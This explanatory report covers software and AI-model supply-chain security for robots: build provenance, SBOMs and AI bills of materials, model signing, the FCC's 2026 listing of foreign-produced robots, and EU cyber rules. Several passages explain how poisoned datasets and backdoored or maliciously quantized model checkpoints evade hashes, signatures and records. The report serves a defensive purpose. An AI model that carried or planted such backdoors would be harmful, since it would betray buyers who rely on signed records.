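For software packages, a buyer may also want to know how the publisher turned source code into the published file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for recording this. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), a SLSA provenance record includes the identity of the build system, its instructions and settings, and hashes of the other packages it used. At Build Level 2, a hosted build service produces and signs the record. At Level 3, the service must also isolate builds from each other and prevent them from accessing its signing keys.

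An attack in May 2026 showed why the separation matters. Attackers published 84 malicious files, all with valid provenance, under the names of 42 packages from TanStack, a JavaScript project. According to SLSA (2026), the attackers had proposed a code change, which an automated check ran with the project's own privileges. The code altered a cache of files that different builds shared to save time. When the official release process loaded the cache, the attackers' code stole a login token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish the packages.

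The provenance correctly named TanStack's repository and release process, so a buyer who checked both would have accepted the packages. Several reports described the records as Level 3, but the SLSA project says the build service met only Level 2 and that true Level 3 separation would have blocked this route. The project has an interest in defending its standard, but its explanation is convincing because Level 3 explicitly forbids one build from altering another's cache. Both release runs that published malicious packages ended in failure, so a simpler measure, an alert for failed runs that publish packages, could also have caught the attack within minutes.

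In an independent rebuild, someone else builds the same source code on a separate machine and compares the result with the published package. The two should differ if an attacker tampered with the original build, but if the attacker put the harmful code in the source, both will contain it and the comparison won't reveal it.

Rebuilding works well when one organisation controls all the builds. Liu and Tsai cite tests in which over 96% of packages in one version of Debian Linux were reproducible. Rebuilding is harder when each maintainer builds packages in their own way, as on PyPI, the main registry for Python. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a reproducible build, which gives the same result from the same inputs, from a verifiable one, whose inputs an outsider can also find. They studied 34,005 packages from PyPI and three other registries.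 Depending on the registry, 53% to 87% of completed rebuilds matched the published package, ignoring differences that do not affect the code, such as timestamps.

Those percentages overstate how many packages a buyer could check, because they leave out rebuilds that failed. The study also had to exclude packages with no valid link to public source code, which made up 14.7% to 42.4% of the total, depending on the registry.

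### A parts list for the robot's model

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the programs and libraries in a product, usually in one of two machine-readable formats, SPDX or CycloneDX. *Mind the Gap* (2026) summarises the US government's minimum contents for an SBOM: each component's supplier, name, version and another identifier, the dependencies between components, the list's author, and the time it was written. A 2025 draft from CISA would add a licence and a hash for each component.

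An AI BOM extends the list to models and datasets. Suppose the warehouse company does its fine-tuning in an adapter and leaves the π0.5 file unchanged, so that the file still matches the hash of the original download. A simplified entry might look like this, with invented names, dates and hashes:

| Field | Entry | How the company knows |
|---|---|---|
| Model | tote-picker 1.4 | It chose the name and version |
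| Base checkpoint | π0.5, from Physical Intelligence, downloaded 12 March 2026 | Its download record |
| Hash of base checkpoint | SHA-256: 4be1…97c2 | It calculated the hash |
| Upstream model | PaliGemma, from Google | The publisher's description |
| Adapter | tote-adapter 1.4, SHA-256: a07d…3f58 | It trained the adapter and calculated the hash |
| Fine-tuning datasets | warehouse-totes, 320 episodes, SHA-256: c95a…08e1; shelf-demos, 500 public episodes, SHA-256: 71fe…b26d | Its own recordings and a download record |
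| Base model's training data | Partly unknown | The publisher's description |
| Licence | The publisher's terms for π0.5; internal use only for the adapter | The licence files |

CycloneDX would store this as a set of linked components. The last column, which is not part of the format, shows how much the quality of the entries varies. The company can check its own hashes at any time, but it has to trust the publisher about what went into π0.5. Sharif points out in a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force that CycloneDX and SPDX describe a model's history without proving it cryptographically. Signing the whole list would show who made the statements but not whether they are true.

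Some tools create the bill of materials while the model is training, rather than leaving someone to fill it in afterwards. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) mentions one called AIBoMGen, which records and signs the datasets, software environment and resulting files. This makes it harder to leave out an embarrassing dataset, though a poisoned one would be listed like any other.

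### Four cases

How much these records help depends on where the harm entered and whether anyone already knows about it.

| Case | What the records show | Who can catch it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody swaps a file in transit | The file does not match its hash or signature | The buyer, before installation |
| A listed library has a known flaw | The list contains an affected version | The owner or robot maker, after somebody publishes the flaw |
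| The list honestly includes a poisoned dataset | Everything matches | Nobody from the records alone; after a discovery elsewhere, owners can find affected models |
| A maker signs a backdoored model | Everything matches | Nobody from the records; possibly a tester or a runtime detector |

The swapped file is the easiest case, if the buyer gets the hash or public key from somewhere the attacker does not control. An attacker who takes over a download page can replace both a model and its published hash. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells buyers to download the company's public certificate and check each model against it. A careful buyer would keep a trusted copy of that certificate instead of fetching a new one each time. The buyer also has to run the check. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that some publishers sign their models,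 but checking signatures during download is still a manual step.

The unsafe policy server in LeRobot is an example of a flaw in a listed library. Once the flaw's details became public in April 2026, a company with an accurate SBOM could have searched for LeRobot 0.5.1 and found every affected robot in minutes. The same search in January would have found nothing wrong, although the maintainers already knew of the problem. The search also depends on correct names. *Poking Around in the Dark* (2026) notes that a missing or misidentified component can lead to a missed flaw or a false alarm.

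In the third case, suppose that shelf-demos already contained three poisoned episodes when the company downloaded it. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* says that a signed hash can show that no poisoning attack has modified a dataset, but this is true only of changes made after the hash was calculated. If the poison was there before then, the hash confirms only that the company has an exact copy of the poisoned version. The AI BOM helps if another user later finds the bad episodes, because the company can then see at once that tote-picker 1.4 needs retraining, which it might otherwise never realize.

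A dishonest maker is the hardest case, because it can produce every record correctly. Liu and Tsai make a similar point about a third party that plants a backdoor while quantizing a model, because its signature on the result is still valid. Repeating the conversion from the clean original would expose that party, but it would not help if the original already had the backdoor, because an honest conversion would reproduce it. After a backdoor is discovered, the signature is some evidence of whose account or key released the file, although the maker could claim that somebody had stolen the account or key.

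### How many publishers sign

Model signing is spreading among large companies. NVIDIA says that since March 2025 it has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. IBM signs all its Granite 4.0 checkpoints on Hugging Face, but still describes model signing as experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's data-science site, that automatically signed each model with the uploader's identity at upload. That approach could reach students and small laboratories, who are unlikely to set up signing themselves.

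There seems to be no recent count of how many model publishers sign their models. The best baseline is *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024), which found that only 0.1% of the changes uploaded to Hugging Face models in 2023 had signatures, and that only 23.9% of those signatures were valid. Those signatures covered individual changes, whereas OMS, which did not yet exist, signs whole models. On Maven Central, a Java registry that requires signatures, 97.1% of files had them. Well-publicised attacks had no measurable effect on signing, so a signing requirement from Hugging Face would probably increase signing more than another warning would.

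Ordinary software is ahead, but by less than one might expect. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion public code changes. Build provenance is rarer. According to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), npm, the main JavaScript registry, introduced it in 2023 and PyPI followed in 2024, but Solarin and colleagues found it on only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry.

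### How complete the lists are

Many SBOMs list components without showing how they connect. In *No Edges, No Verdict*, Zięba-Kozarzewski (2026) studied 78,612 SBOMs from public code repositories. Of those a program could read, 52.9% left out the dependency field, which the US minimum requires. The share was still 42.3% after excluding files from a single automated project that had helped produce nearly half of the collection.

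These gaps matter because some security tools ignore a flaw if the SBOM shows no path from the main program to the flawed library. In a small test on 18 SBOMs, that rule dismissed 5 of 14 flaws that attackers had already exploited elsewhere. One was Log4Shell, a flaw in a Java logging library. The tools should treat a missing path as unknown rather than as proof of safety.

Software bills of materials (SBOMs) also vary with the tool that generates them. *Mind the Gap* compared three popular generators and found that only one, cdxgen, filled in the SBOM's author. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) cites an earlier study in which only 1% of SBOMs for a set of Docker images met all the US minimum requirements.

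AI BOMs are less mature. Erfan and colleagues used an automatic tool to generate them for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. Their completeness scores averaged 54.31 out of 100, and the highest was 68.7. Licences appeared in 73.14% of the BOMs and training datasets in 39.35%. Nearly all the BOMs had a description, but only 0.22% had a meaningful one.

Part of this result reflects the tool, which apparently cannot extract several fields, including intended use, that were empty in all 97,940 lists. Other figures are probably higher because the sample consists of popular models. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), which covers 1.92 million Hugging Face models regardless of popularity, reports that only 7.1% declare their training datasets and 29.6% name a base model. If the models trained on a dataset that poisoned a robot are typical of these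 uploads, most of them might be impossible to trace.

Every ROS 2 package includes a file with its name, version, licence and dependencies, so much of the information for a robot's SBOM already exists. General tools such as Syft can list the installed packages in a ROS 2 Docker image, but they may miss code that a developer compiled by hand or copied into the project. They may also record the links between items poorly. When Zięba-Kozarzewski used Syft on 11 large Docker images for other kinds of software, over 91% of the items in each list were not linked to any other item.

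Motor controller firmware is harder still, because it is on a separate chip that a scan of the robot's main computer does not reach. The drive maker would have to supply its own list, and the robot maker would have to add it to the robot's. Public evidence that any robot maker does this is lacking. RoboticsTomorrow's *The Missing Layers in the Robotics Security Stack*, an opinion article by a technology investor, treats standard SBOMs as something robotics still needs. A buyer should at least ask for the model and firmware version of every drive, since advisories like the one for Siemens' SINAMICS drives are of little use without them.

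### Should suppliers disclose what is inside?

The best argument for disclosure is that owners cannot respond to a flaw in a part they do not know they have. With an SBOM, owners of ABB controllers could have learned that the CODESYS vulnerabilities affected them, and buyers could have seen which rival products contained the same code. Buyers seem to care about this. In a small survey by Plexal and GCSCC, 28% of participants' organisations had changed vendors over trust or compliance problems.

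Suppliers object to the cost, with some justification. Generating a bill of materials takes little work, but somebody has to correct it, update it with every release and investigate the alerts it triggers. SLSA acknowledges that few organisations can check every record for every package they use, and suggests that a trusted verifier do the checks once and publish a signed summary. This would suit a small robot maker, though an attacker who deceived the verifier could get a malicious package accepted by everyone who relied on it.

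Trade secrecy is a more serious objection for models than for ordinary libraries. A list of datasets could show a competitor how a company trained its robot, and Plexal and GCSCC describe a model's intellectual property as extremely valuable. A supplier could give the full list only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, or it could publish hashes without names. If researchers found that a public dataset was poisoned, an owner could check whether the dataset's hash was on the list. But removing even one episode before training would change the hash and hide the match, so the supplier would need to list a hash for each episode.

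The last objection is that records can make buyers overconfident. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) warns of an "illusion of completeness", because tools easily fill in the mandatory SPDX and CycloneDX fields, which mostly describe the list itself. The supplier's name and the licence, which a buyer is more likely to need, are often missing.

This is a good reason to make gaps visible but a poor reason to keep the list secret. CycloneDX lets an author state whether a list is complete, but Zięba-Kozarzewski found such statements in only 59 of 61,691 CycloneDX files. As a condition of purchase, a buyer could require suppliers to include this statement and to write "unknown" where they do not know what a part contains.

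## Country of origin as a test of trust

A buyer who cannot tell from tests or records whether a robot is safe may have to decide whether to trust its maker. A government can make a similar decision for a whole market. The United States did so in July 2026, based on where a robot and its parts are made.

### The listing of 28 July 2026

Most electronic devices need authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone may import, market or sell them in the US. The FCC keeps a Covered List of equipment judged to pose an unacceptable national security risk, and equipment on the list cannot get that authorisation. In a notice of 28 July, the FCC added all "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to the list, except those that the Department of War, the US defence department, has approved (FCC, 2026). An interagency body convened by the White House had sent the FCC a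 national security determination the day before, and the law requires the FCC to act on such determinations.

The first entries on the FCC's list, in March 2021, named Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies. Since December 2025 the FCC has also listed whole categories of foreign-made products, starting with drones and consumer routers. It added robots and power inverters on the same day. For robots, only the place of production matters, not the nationality of the maker.

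Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List* gives the full definition. An advanced robotic device is a mobile machine that meets all of these conditions:

- It can move or navigate on the ground.
- It operates at a distance from a human operator, following commands or sensor data.
- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station.
- It has a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls its navigation, data collection or remote operation. AI model weights count as software.

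The warehouse robot meets every condition, as do humanoids and robot dogs. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) notes that robot vacuums and lawn mowers can too. According to Crowell's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), FCC guidance of 20 August added that automated guided vehicles, which carry goods along set paths, may be covered.

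The definition excludes road and rail vehicles, drones, underwater vehicles, medical devices and fixed robots such as factory arms. If the warehouse company bolted its robot's arm to the floor, the arm would fall outside the rule, even with the same VLA, motor controllers and update service. A fixed arm is less useful to a spy because it cannot carry cameras through a building, but it can injure somebody or ruin goods just as well.

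The restriction applies only to new models. A fact sheet, FCC (2026), confirms that owners can keep using their robots and that shops can keep importing and selling models the FCC has already authorised. Sales to the federal government are also exempt. This is odd, given that the government considers these products an unacceptable risk, although federal agencies have their own purchasing rules.

The protection for older models may not last. FDD's *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, describes how the FCC moved in June to bar imports of older, previously approved equipment from companies on the list. That rule doesn't cover robot makers that aren't on the list, but the FCC could presumably do something similar for robots.

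### How the 65% test works

"Foreign-produced" sounds like a question about where a factory is, but for robots it is partly a question about the cost of components. A robot escapes the label only if it qualifies as a "domestic end product" under federal purchasing rules. The maker must manufacture it in the United States, and its components must satisfy

D / (D + F) > t

where D is the cost of the domestic components, F is the cost of the foreign ones and t is the threshold. Law firms have published different figures for t in 2029. K&L Gates gives 70%, while Crowell gives 75%. The regulation itself, *25.101 General*, settles the matter: t is 65% for items delivered from 2024 to 2028 and 75% from 2029.

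Suppose the warehouse robot is assembled in Ohio from $20,000 worth of components, $14,000 of them American. At 70% American content, it would qualify in 2028 but not in 2029, even though its design and security hadn't changed.

The FCC's test counts parts from allied countries as foreign. The Department of War's test for its own purchases, set out in *Subpart 225.1*, also credits parts from "qualifying" countries. If $10,000 of the robot's parts were American, $6,000 came from qualifying countries and $4,000 came from elsewhere, the robot would score 80% under the military's test and 50% under the FCC's. The military could therefore treat the robot as domestic even though it would count as foreign-produced for a private warehouse.

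Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), the fullest of the legal analyses, notes that the definition of a robot includes model weights but that coverage depends entirely on hardware. An American-built robot could therefore run a checkpoint from any country without being covered. The Department of War does ask where a robot's design and software come from, but only when a maker needs its approval.

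### Who has won approval

A maker whose robot fails the test can apply to the Department of War for a conditional approval. The application covers ownership, suppliers and a bill of materials. It must also include a plan for moving production to the United States, with figures for hiring, factory space and investment. Sidley reports that a company officer must certify the application, that the company then files quarterly reports, and that breaking the commitments can end the approval and bar the company from applying again.

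The first two approvals went to Husqvarna, a Swedish maker of robotic lawn mowers, on 9 September and to ANSCER Robotics, an Indian maker of warehouse robots, on 18 September. Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers* reports that neither approval has an end date, provided the company keeps to its production plan and its products pass updated vetting. Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) lists five more companies approved by late October: Matic, Volley Automation, Vulcan Robotics and Haystack Robotics from the US, and T-Robotics from South Korea. None of the seven companies is Chinese. Four are American, so the rule affects American brands as well as foreign ones.

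*FCC Adds Exemptions To Drone, Router, Robotics Bans* (Dreid, 2026) reported on 18 November that the FCC had since added more robot exemptions. A week later, Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List, Reports Conditional Approvals Granted* (2026) put the total at 71 companies across drones, routers, inverters and robots. The average review took 24 days, down from 40. The FCC says these companies have promised $4.4 billion of investment and 4,700 jobs, an average of about $62 million and 66 jobs per company.

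### Chips, parts lists and tariffs

The FCC has also begun to restrict individual parts. Since 13 October it has refused to authorise certain devices that contain a "logic-bearing" component, such as a processor chip, made by a company on the Covered List. The ban applies if the listed company could not have got authorisation for the finished product itself, regardless of where the device was built. Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, describes the first cases, which the FCC announced on 22 October. The FCC had blocked a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter because they contained chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary.

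Under this rule, a chip made by a foreign robot company is acceptable unless the list names that company or its parent. Manufacturers have no complete list of the subsidiaries to avoid. Huawei's 2023 filing with the FCC, for example, left out its subsidiary HiSilicon.

Also on 22 October, the FCC allowed Intel to make hardware changes to automated guided vehicles in its factories for one year. This was the first hardware waiver for robots, and it applies to machines already in use. The FCC kept the changes confidential, so other factory owners cannot easily tell whether they could get a similar waiver.

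K&L Gates reports that the FCC has further proposals pending. One would have companies disclose hardware and software bills of materials, which could help the FCC find products that contain a banned chip. Another would cut the number of foreign robots that may be imported for research and development from 4,000 to 40. Forty would be plenty for a laboratory looking for security flaws, but perhaps too few for a company testing a large fleet.

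Under an order of 29 October, laboratories that test equipment for FCC authorisation will also have to be in the US or in an economy that has a reciprocal agreement with it. Legal 500's *FCC Further Restricts Foreign Participation In Equipment Authorization Program* (2026) puts China's current share of this testing at 82.3%. Many robot makers will therefore need a new laboratory, even if their products are exempt from the Covered List.

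The FCC's robot listing leaves out fixed arms and loose components, but a separate action could cover them. On 28 October, President Trump signed a proclamation finding that imports of robotics, industrial machinery and their parts threaten national security. Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026) explains that the proclamation imposes no tariffs or quotas for now. Officials must first negotiate with trading partners, and the government may later impose such measures or support American production.

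Several of these measures have deadlines that a robot maker or buyer would need to plan around.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| About 26 April 2027 | Officials' update to the president on the trade talks falls due |
| 1 January 2028 | Applications for conditional approval of robots close |
| 1 December 2028 | The transition to the new rules for test laboratories ends |
| 1 January 2029 | The threshold for American parts rises to 75%, and the waiver for software updates may end |

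An American manufacturer does not need approval to launch a robot with 70% American parts in 2028. If the launch is delayed until 2029, the robot will count as foreign-produced, but the deadline to apply for approval will have passed a year earlier.

### The government's argument

The FCC's notice quotes only short passages of the national security determination. Together with the incidents that officials cited, they suggest an argument along these lines:

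1. Makers keep access to their robots after selling them.
2. Foreign governments can compel makers to use that access, or can exploit it themselves.
3. Buyers cannot reliably detect such misuse.
4. The place of production should therefore decide which robots may enter the market.

The evidence for continuing access is strong. The determination cites the undisclosed remote-access service in a Unitree robot dog, the 2025 Bluetooth flaw in several Unitree models, and the early-2026 flaw that exposed thousands of home robots. The home-robot flaw shows how much can be done through a maker's servers, and ordinary update services give a maker similar reach.

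The claim about compulsion has much less support. The quoted passages warn that "malign actors" could spy on Americans or commandeer robots, but they identify no law that would force a maker to help and no case in which a government ordered one to. The fear is still reasonable, because governments have many kinds of power over companies on their territory, and a company that received a secret order might be unable to tell its customers. But this is a reason to distinguish between governments, and the listing initially gives a robot built in Sweden the same status as one built in China.

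A government can also use a maker's access without the maker's cooperation, as Russian intelligence officers allegedly did in the Havex campaign. Moving a robot factory to the United States would not prevent that kind of attack.

Backdoors are hard to detect, whatever the supplier's nationality. Neither acceptance tests nor a valid signature can rule one out, and a dormant command channel might send almost no data until somebody used it. An American buyer would find a backdoor planted by an employee of an American company just as hard to detect as one planted by a foreign supplier.

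These premises alone do not justify a rule about place of production. The best additional reason is that officials can check where a factory is and what its parts cost, but not what a company intends. Lists of named companies are also easy to get around and can be incomplete, as the omission of HiSilicon shows. A rule that covers every foreign factory would include those of a new subsidiary with an unfamiliar name.

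The determination's second reason, which is unrelated to spying, is that dependence on foreign robots could disrupt the American economy and national security. If another country stopped exporting motors, a US robot industry that relied on them would be in trouble no matter how secure the motors were. A test based on the cost of domestic parts suits this problem quite well, but the government also uses it for remote access, where it works poorly.

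### Control and production are different things

The table illustrates the gap with hypothetical robots whose makers are not themselves named on the Covered List and have no conditional approval.

| Robot in 2028 | Foreign-produced? | Who could send it a harmful update? |
|---|---|---|
| American company, built in Mexico from American parts | Yes | An American company |
| Swedish company, built in Sweden | Yes | A Swedish company |
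| Chinese-owned company, built in Ohio with 70% American parts | No | A Chinese-owned company |
| American company, built in Ohio with 70% American parts and a foreign cloud service | No | An American company or its foreign cloud provider |

In the rule's favor, an American factory gives the authorities a site to inspect and people to sue or arrest, which might discourage a company from planting anything malicious. This would help less if the people who write and sign the updates worked abroad.

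Measuring parts by cost creates a similar problem. A $10 radio module makes up only 0.05% of the component cost of a robot with $20,000 of parts, yet it may be the part that gives an outsider access. An expensive aluminium frame affects the robot's score far more, though it is useless for spying. The October rule on chips handles this better because it concerns parts that can run instructions, but it covers only the products of listed companies.

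Robots built in the US also share a great deal of software with robots built elsewhere. The unsafe policy server in LeRobot affected anyone who exposed it to a network, and a hijacked ROS 2 package or a backdoored public checkpoint would likewise affect robots regardless of where they were built. The strongest reply is that a rule can be worth having without solving everything, and removing foreign-made robots at least removes some makers with a direct channel into American buildings. It is unknown how many dangerous channels this removes.

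### Flaws as evidence of hostile intent

K&L Gates notes that the determination relies on documented incidents rather than theoretical risks. These incidents are better evidence of careless engineering than of state direction. The researchers who found the flaws did not report that any government had used them.

The American company SharkNinja made much the same mistake as the Chinese company DJI, and building SharkNinja's vacuums in the US would not have fixed its server permissions. If the concern is bad security, the natural remedy is a security requirement for every maker.

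The government has a fair answer to part of this. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) lists unauthorised remote access among the risks, and a hostile intelligence service can exploit an accidental flaw as easily as a planted one. A state might also prefer accidental flaws, since it can deny any part in them. But these arguments apply to flaws in American robots too. A rule about origin needs evidence that foreign-made robots have more such flaws, or that foreign makers are more likely to leave them open on purpose. The cited incidents cannot show either, particularly as researchers have concentrated on Unitree.

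### Security and industrial policy

Critics suspect that the rule is partly a way to bring factories to the United States, and the government is fairly open about this aim. *Tip of the Spear* (Goel, Inman and colleagues, 2026) calls the Covered List a tool of "security-driven industrial policy". Every application must include a production plan, and the FCC's chairman has praised the list for generating "a surge in investment in American manufacturing".

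Power inverters are the clearest example. In August the FCC published a Department of War finding that foreign-produced inverters eligible for a US manufacturing tax credit do not pose the unacceptable risks described a month earlier. But eligibility for the credit is not evidence that an inverter is protected from being switched off remotely.

A defender could say that domestic capacity is itself a form of security. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Proclamation On Imports Of Robotics, Industrial Machinery* (2026) reports the Commerce Department's finding that the United States relies on imports for most types of robotics and doesn't produce enough to meet its national security needs. Approval also involves reviewing a company's ownership and suppliers, so a promise of jobs is not enough by itself.

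Still, if buyers cannot find a backdoor in months of testing, officials are unlikely to rule one out in reviews that average 24 days. The officials must be relying mainly on a judgement about the company, which is sensible. But wanting to keep its factory in Sweden does not make a company less trustworthy.

Industry opinion is divided. Two days after the listing, the FCC published favourable comments in *What They Are Saying* (2026), although an agency's own selection of supporters is weak evidence of general opinion. FDD supports tougher action against the listed companies, and in *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) it tells the FCC that these companies remain in the American market because they are so well integrated into supply chains.

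The technology trade association CCIA (2026) wants rules to "target identifiable threats". It estimates that the FCC's 2026 Covered List actions could cost $5.3 billion over five years, or about $7.7 billion if the FCC adopts its further proposals. These figures cover all the product categories, not only robots, and come from an opponent of the rules. According to an article on Project DISCO, goods from a close ally do not present the same national security concerns. The approvals for Swedish, Indian and South Korean companies partly answer this objection, though each company had to promise American production in return.

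Chen (2026), in *FCC robot restrictions cast uncertainty over Unitree and China's consumer robotics exports*, reports concern that the rule may shut Chinese robot makers' future products out of the US market. Although the rule applies to every foreign country, Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* says it is widely understood to be aimed at Chinese technology.

### Keeping old robots patched

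The listing could also have made existing robots less secure. Under FCC rules in force since December 2025, the maker of a device on the Covered List cannot use the usual procedure for modifying an authorised product. Sidley points out that, without special relief, a robot authorised before 28 July could not have received even a minor security patch.

The FCC therefore issued a waiver on the same day. It permits software and firmware updates that prevent harm to consumers, including those that fix vulnerabilities or keep a robot compatible with other systems. The waiver is meant to allow updates like Unitree's September firmware for the G1 EDU, which reportedly blocks the UniBLEed attack. Hardware changes need a separate waiver.

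The software waiver runs until at least 1 January 2029. A warehouse robot bought in 2026 could easily have years of work left by then, and researchers will keep finding flaws in it. If the waiver ended, the owner would have to choose between running a robot with known, unpatched flaws and scrapping one that otherwise worked. That outcome is probably avoidable, since the FCC extended and expanded its similar waivers for drones and routers in May 2026 and has proposed putting some of this relief into its permanent rules. Until it does, a buyer has no guarantee of patches for the robot's whole working life.

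Continued updates carry their own risk because they use the same channel that worries the government. A maker the government distrusts may still send new firmware to every robot it has already sold in the country. Blocking updates would leave known flaws unpatched, so the waiver is the better choice for most owners. But it means the listing does little to limit supplier access to robots already in use.

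### Other places to draw the line

The United States has used narrower tests before. Its Commerce Department restricts internet-connected cars and their components if they have a link to China or Russia. Sidley considers these restrictions the closest precedent for the robot listing and notes that they start with software for the 2027 model year and extend to connectivity hardware for the 2030 model year. The robot listing gave manufacturers no similar transition period.

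| Test | US example | What it can miss | Whom it can burden without good reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named company | Huawei and ZTE listings | New companies and unlisted subsidiaries | Makers of harmless products that contain a listed company's chip |
| Link to a named country | Connected cars | Careless or hacked makers elsewhere | Honest companies with links to China or Russia |
| Place of production | Robots | Foreign control of American factories, and foreign software | Makers in allied countries, and American companies that build abroad |

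If the main fear is that a particular government will give orders to a manufacturer, the test used for cars fits better than the one used for robots, because it concerns links to that government's country. The car test would also let Husqvarna sell lawn mowers without promising to build them in America. Its weakness is that officials must trace ownership and control, which companies can disguise.

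Lawyers and economists also disagree about how well the broad approach will hold up in court. In comments on the router listing, the Technology Policy Institute (2026) argues that the FCC's slower, more targeted action against Huawei and ZTE was better able to survive a legal challenge. Goel and colleagues think the broad approach is hard to undo in court. A robot maker deciding whether to move a factory cannot safely assume either view is right.

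The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, sets security duties for connected products wherever they are made. Such a rule would apply to SharkNinja's servers as much as to DJI's, and would address most of the flaws that the American determination cites. It would protect less against a maker that met every technical requirement and later obeyed a secret order from its government. For that risk, somebody still has to judge the maker and the country whose laws it must follow.

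## What suppliers must do and what buyers can check

The first duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act took effect in September 2026. A second law, the Machinery Regulation, will soon require new machines to protect their safety functions against tampering. Both laws would cover the warehouse robot if its maker sold it in the EU.

| Date | Law | What begins |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act | Makers must report exploited flaws and severe incidents |
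| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation | New machines must resist tampering and record changes to their software |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act | Newly sold products must meet the security, update and SBOM rules |
| By 2 August 2028 | Machinery Regulation | Extra requirements for high-risk AI in machines |

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that a correction of July 2023 moved the date from 14 January, which some guides still give.

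### Reporting attacks within 24 hours

The European Commission's web page *Cyber Resilience Act* sets out the reporting deadlines. A maker that learns of an actively exploited flaw or a severe security incident has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a full notification. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited flaw, or within a month for a severe incident. The maker reports once, through a shared platform that normally alerts both a national response team and ENISA.

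These duties also cover robots already in use. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that they continue after a maker stops supporting a product. A maker doesn't have to search its old models for problems, but it must report any it learns about.

Many flaws that researchers have found in robots, such as Unitree's Bluetooth flaws, would probably not have triggered these duties, because nobody has reported criminals exploiting them. A maker that knew of such a flaw would not have to report it until somebody exploited it.

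A break-in at the maker itself is more likely to count, because the Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), treats an incident as severe if it could lead to malicious code in a product. An intrusion like the one at the ROS build farm would qualify if it happened to a robot maker, even if nobody found a tampered package. The maker would also have to tell the affected users, who might not otherwise hear of it.

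### Updates, parts lists and free software

From 11 December 2027, a new robot must have secure default settings and protect its programs, commands and configuration against unauthorised changes. The maker's cloud service counts as part of the product if the robot needs it for one of its functions. A maker that breaks the main requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

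The Act also requires the maker to draw up an SBOM, but the list only has to cover top-level dependencies, so a library several steps down may not appear. The maker must show the SBOM to the authorities on request but need not give it to customers. A buyer who wants it, or a fuller one, has to ask for it in the contract.

Makers must generally fix security flaws for at least five years, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary of the guidance that the Commission adopted in July. They should offer longer support for products that customers will use for longer, which matters for robots because industrial machines often last 20 years or more. In *European Commission publishes final Cyber Resilience Act implementation guidance*, the Cybersecurity Coalition welcomes another part of the guidance, which makes routine security fixes less likely to trigger heavy compliance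 work.

The main duties generally don't apply to robots that reach the market before 11 December 2027, unless someone substantially modifies them later. The warehouse company could buy a robot in November 2027 and get much weaker legal protection than a customer who bought the same model in late December.

Open Source For You, a technology magazine, reports that the July guidance exempts freely available open-source software from the Act unless it is part of a commercial activity, such as selling a paid edition or making donations effectively compulsory. A volunteer who maintains a laser-scanner driver is probably exempt. A foundation that gives long-term support to software meant for commercial use counts as a "steward" and has lighter duties. It must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they cannot fine it.

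A robot maker that builds the volunteer's driver or a downloaded checkpoint into its product has to choose it carefully and is responsible for the security of the whole robot. It is less clear whether the Act covers a checkpoint that a publisher offers on its own, because the Act defines software as computer code and a checkpoint may contain only numbers.

### Tampering with safety functions

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), deals with security only where it affects safety. Connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, must not create a hazard. The machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely and record every intervention in that software, including authorised ones. An owner could then check whether a technician had changed a speed limit.

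The rule covers more than internet connections. In Industrial Vehicle Technology International's *What the new cyber security regulations mean for OEMs*, Sylvie Mbayin, a security specialist at the component maker Danfoss, warns that a signal on a CAN bus, a simple cable network common in vehicles and machines, also counts as a network connection. She says that calibration data currently has no protection, and that the only symptom of tampering with a farm machine might be a harvest 20% below expectations. A false wheel diameter stored in a robot's motor controller is the same kind of problem.

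A planned European standard, EN 50742, explains how to meet the requirement. According to IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, the maker first lists the software, data and connections that affect safety, then works out who could attack them and how easily, and finally gives each safety function a security level from 0 to 3. Level 0 is for completely isolated networks, and level 3 is for machines where an attack is highly likely. Makers can instead follow IEC 62443, an established family of standards for industrial security.

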